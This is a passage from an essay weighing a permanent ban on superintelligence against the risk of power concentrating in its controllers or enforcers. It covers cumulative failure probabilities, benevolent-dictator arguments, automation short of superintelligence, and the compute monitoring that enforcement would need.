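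Bostrom's 97 percent is a poor guide to how much risk of domination to accept, because a controller who dominated everyone might keep them alive, and longer lives would then mean longer oppression. If superintelligence always extended life to 1,400 years, and each year under a tyrant were as bad as a free year is good, the acceptable risk of tyranny would be about 49 percent. That figure counts only people alive today, but a lasting regime would also rule everyone born later.

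Supporters of a permanent ban can answer that good conditions may not last. Once superintelligence exists, people have to restrain its controllers every year, through changes of government, wars and economic crises, and they might never recover from a single failure. If the chance of an irreversible failure is 0.5 percent a year, the chance of at least one in a century is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent

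The risk is about 5 percent over ten years but more than 99 percent over a thousand. A danger that seems tolerable to one government could therefore be nearly certain by the time of its distant successors.

The calculation assumes that the risk stays at 0.5 percent a year however long the restraints have worked. If institutions improved enough to halve the yearly risk every 20 years, the total risk would be about 13 percent after a century and would never exceed 14 percent. The calculation also assumes that every failure is permanent. If people could reverse half of them, the chance of a permanent one within a century would be about 22 percent. Nobody has good evidence for the 0.5 percent figure, so the example shows only how a small yearly risk accumulates.

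A ban can fail too. If it has a 0.5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 39 percent chance of collapsing within a century. The first country to build superintelligence might then be one that had cheated, while the others had nothing comparable. A collapse would not always be that bad, because other countries might notice the project and stop it. A permanent ban is safer than shared, well-regulated superintelligence only if the ban fails less often or its failure does less harm.

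A later government could repeal even a permanent ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, yet Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. I think the best reason to call a ban permanent is political. If a ban ends when the world is ready, a government that expects to control the superintelligence has a motive to declare it ready. A conditional ban could reduce this danger by leaving the choice to countries and legislatures that would lose from a bad decision.

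### A well-meaning controller

A controller might use the power well, though 80,000 Hours finds the arguments for this plausible but not very compelling. Superintelligence could create so much wealth that a ruler could make everyone richer than today's richest people while giving up little. Dictators often use repression to stay in office, and one who could never lose power would need it less. The controller might also have taken power reluctantly, to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI.

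But people who are willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and a ruler who started out kind would face no consequences for changing. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled two countries under very different restraints. At home he was a constitutional monarch who had to work with a parliament. The Congo was in effect his private property from 1885 to 1908, and his agents ran a system of forced labour there that contributed to the deaths of perhaps millions of people. An international campaign helped make him give it up. Under a world ruler, there would be nobody out of the ruler's reach to organise such a campaign.

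A ruler who stayed kind could still make mistakes that nobody could correct. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* warns that a sole ruler might be surrounded by people and AI systems that never seriously disagreed. An aligned superintelligence could offer honest criticism, but only to a controller who wanted it. If the Victorians had held such power, they might have made their moral blind spots permanent.

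*The value of moral diversity* also estimates how many people should hold power. If one person in 10,000 has both the right values and a strong commitment to acting on them, a group of ten rulers has a 0.1 percent chance of including such a person, while a group of 10,000 has a 63 percent chance. But larger groups are also more likely to include someone who wants to destroy a great deal. In Forethought's simple models, the best number is between 10,000 and a million, though this depends on guesses about how common each type is. The models also assume that powerholders differ as much as people picked at random, whereas members of a group that seized power together would probably think alike. Forethought expects the true best number to be higher, partly because the models leave out fairness.

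Fairness matters even if the ruler makes no mistakes. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By that standard, rule by a benevolent controller would wrong people even if they lived well. But the objection is to unaccountable rule, so it would not apply to a superintelligence that answered to institutions able to overrule its operators. It supports a permanent ban only if no such institutions could last.

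### AI short of superintelligence

A ban limited to superintelligence might come too late. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI that was only as good as they were but more obedient. AI could also take over most jobs without exceeding the best humans at them. Control of AI hardware is already concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power.

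Even a careful delay could leave these dangers in place. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Plan A, economic growth still roughly doubles every year while the world waits for superintelligence. Growth that fast would presumably involve much automation, so most people's labour could lose its value well before 2040.

This objection is stronger against some arguments for a ban than others. A limit on how capable anyone's AI may become, even one above human level, helps followers catch up with the leader and so makes a decisive advantage over other countries less likely. It does much less to protect citizens whose government already has enough AI to replace them. Supporters who mainly fear world domination can therefore defend a narrow ban, but those who fear domestic tyranny or gradual disempowerment also need rules on how governments and employers use weaker AI.

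They could also lower the limit. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research. They would prohibit new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 needed. A lower limit would prevent more of the dangers, but the world would give up more of the benefits, and existing models would remain in use.

### The power to enforce a ban

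To enforce a permanent ban, somebody would have to find and stop anyone who tried to build superintelligence. The Intelligence Curse, a series of online essays, objects that locking down, pausing or centralising AI requires a "dramatic concentration of power" in a few hands.

The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would give its enforcers a good deal of power. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Governments would restrict research and interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do it. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. If sanctions didn't stop a country from working towards superintelligence, members could disrupt its projects.

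Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse some of these powers, but reply that without a ban, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This argument depends on much of the domination claim, because if AI would otherwise spread among many companies and countries, the enforcers of a ban might have more power than anyone would have had without it.

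But the power to stop a project is much narrower than command of a superintelligence, and governments could divide it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that countries wouldn't trust one another to enforce an agreement against themselves, and suggests that a technical body with staff from several countries could check compliance. Under Plan A, either the United States or China could eventually stop the chips in data centres from running. Chip makers would have to register and accept inspections. Astral Codex Ten compares these rules to American rules for makers of addictive medicines, which haven't produced a police state. The blog acknowledges that a government might adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as the ban on training new open-weight models, and leave out the parts that spread it, such as the duty to publish algorithms.

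Enforcement could become more intrusive the longer a ban lasted. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. After five more years of progress at that rate, an equally capable model would need only 0.02 to 0.04 percent. Inspectors might then have to watch ordinary computers as well as data centres.

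The restrictions on research are supposed to prevent this. If they stopped algorithms from improving, the enforcers would need no more power in a century than they had at the start. In *Why a research ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that if people could train powerful AI on consumer hardware, measures would have to become onerous and would fail sooner. An essay in Persuasion warns that within a few years superintelligence might need so few resources that monitoring would be impossible.

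A permanent ban would require either suppressing a branch of research indefinitely or accepting surveillance that kept expanding. The governments that enforced it would also need watching, because the monitored data centres would be in their territory. If one of them left the agreement, it could use the chips in its data centres to build a superintelligence while most other countries had none.
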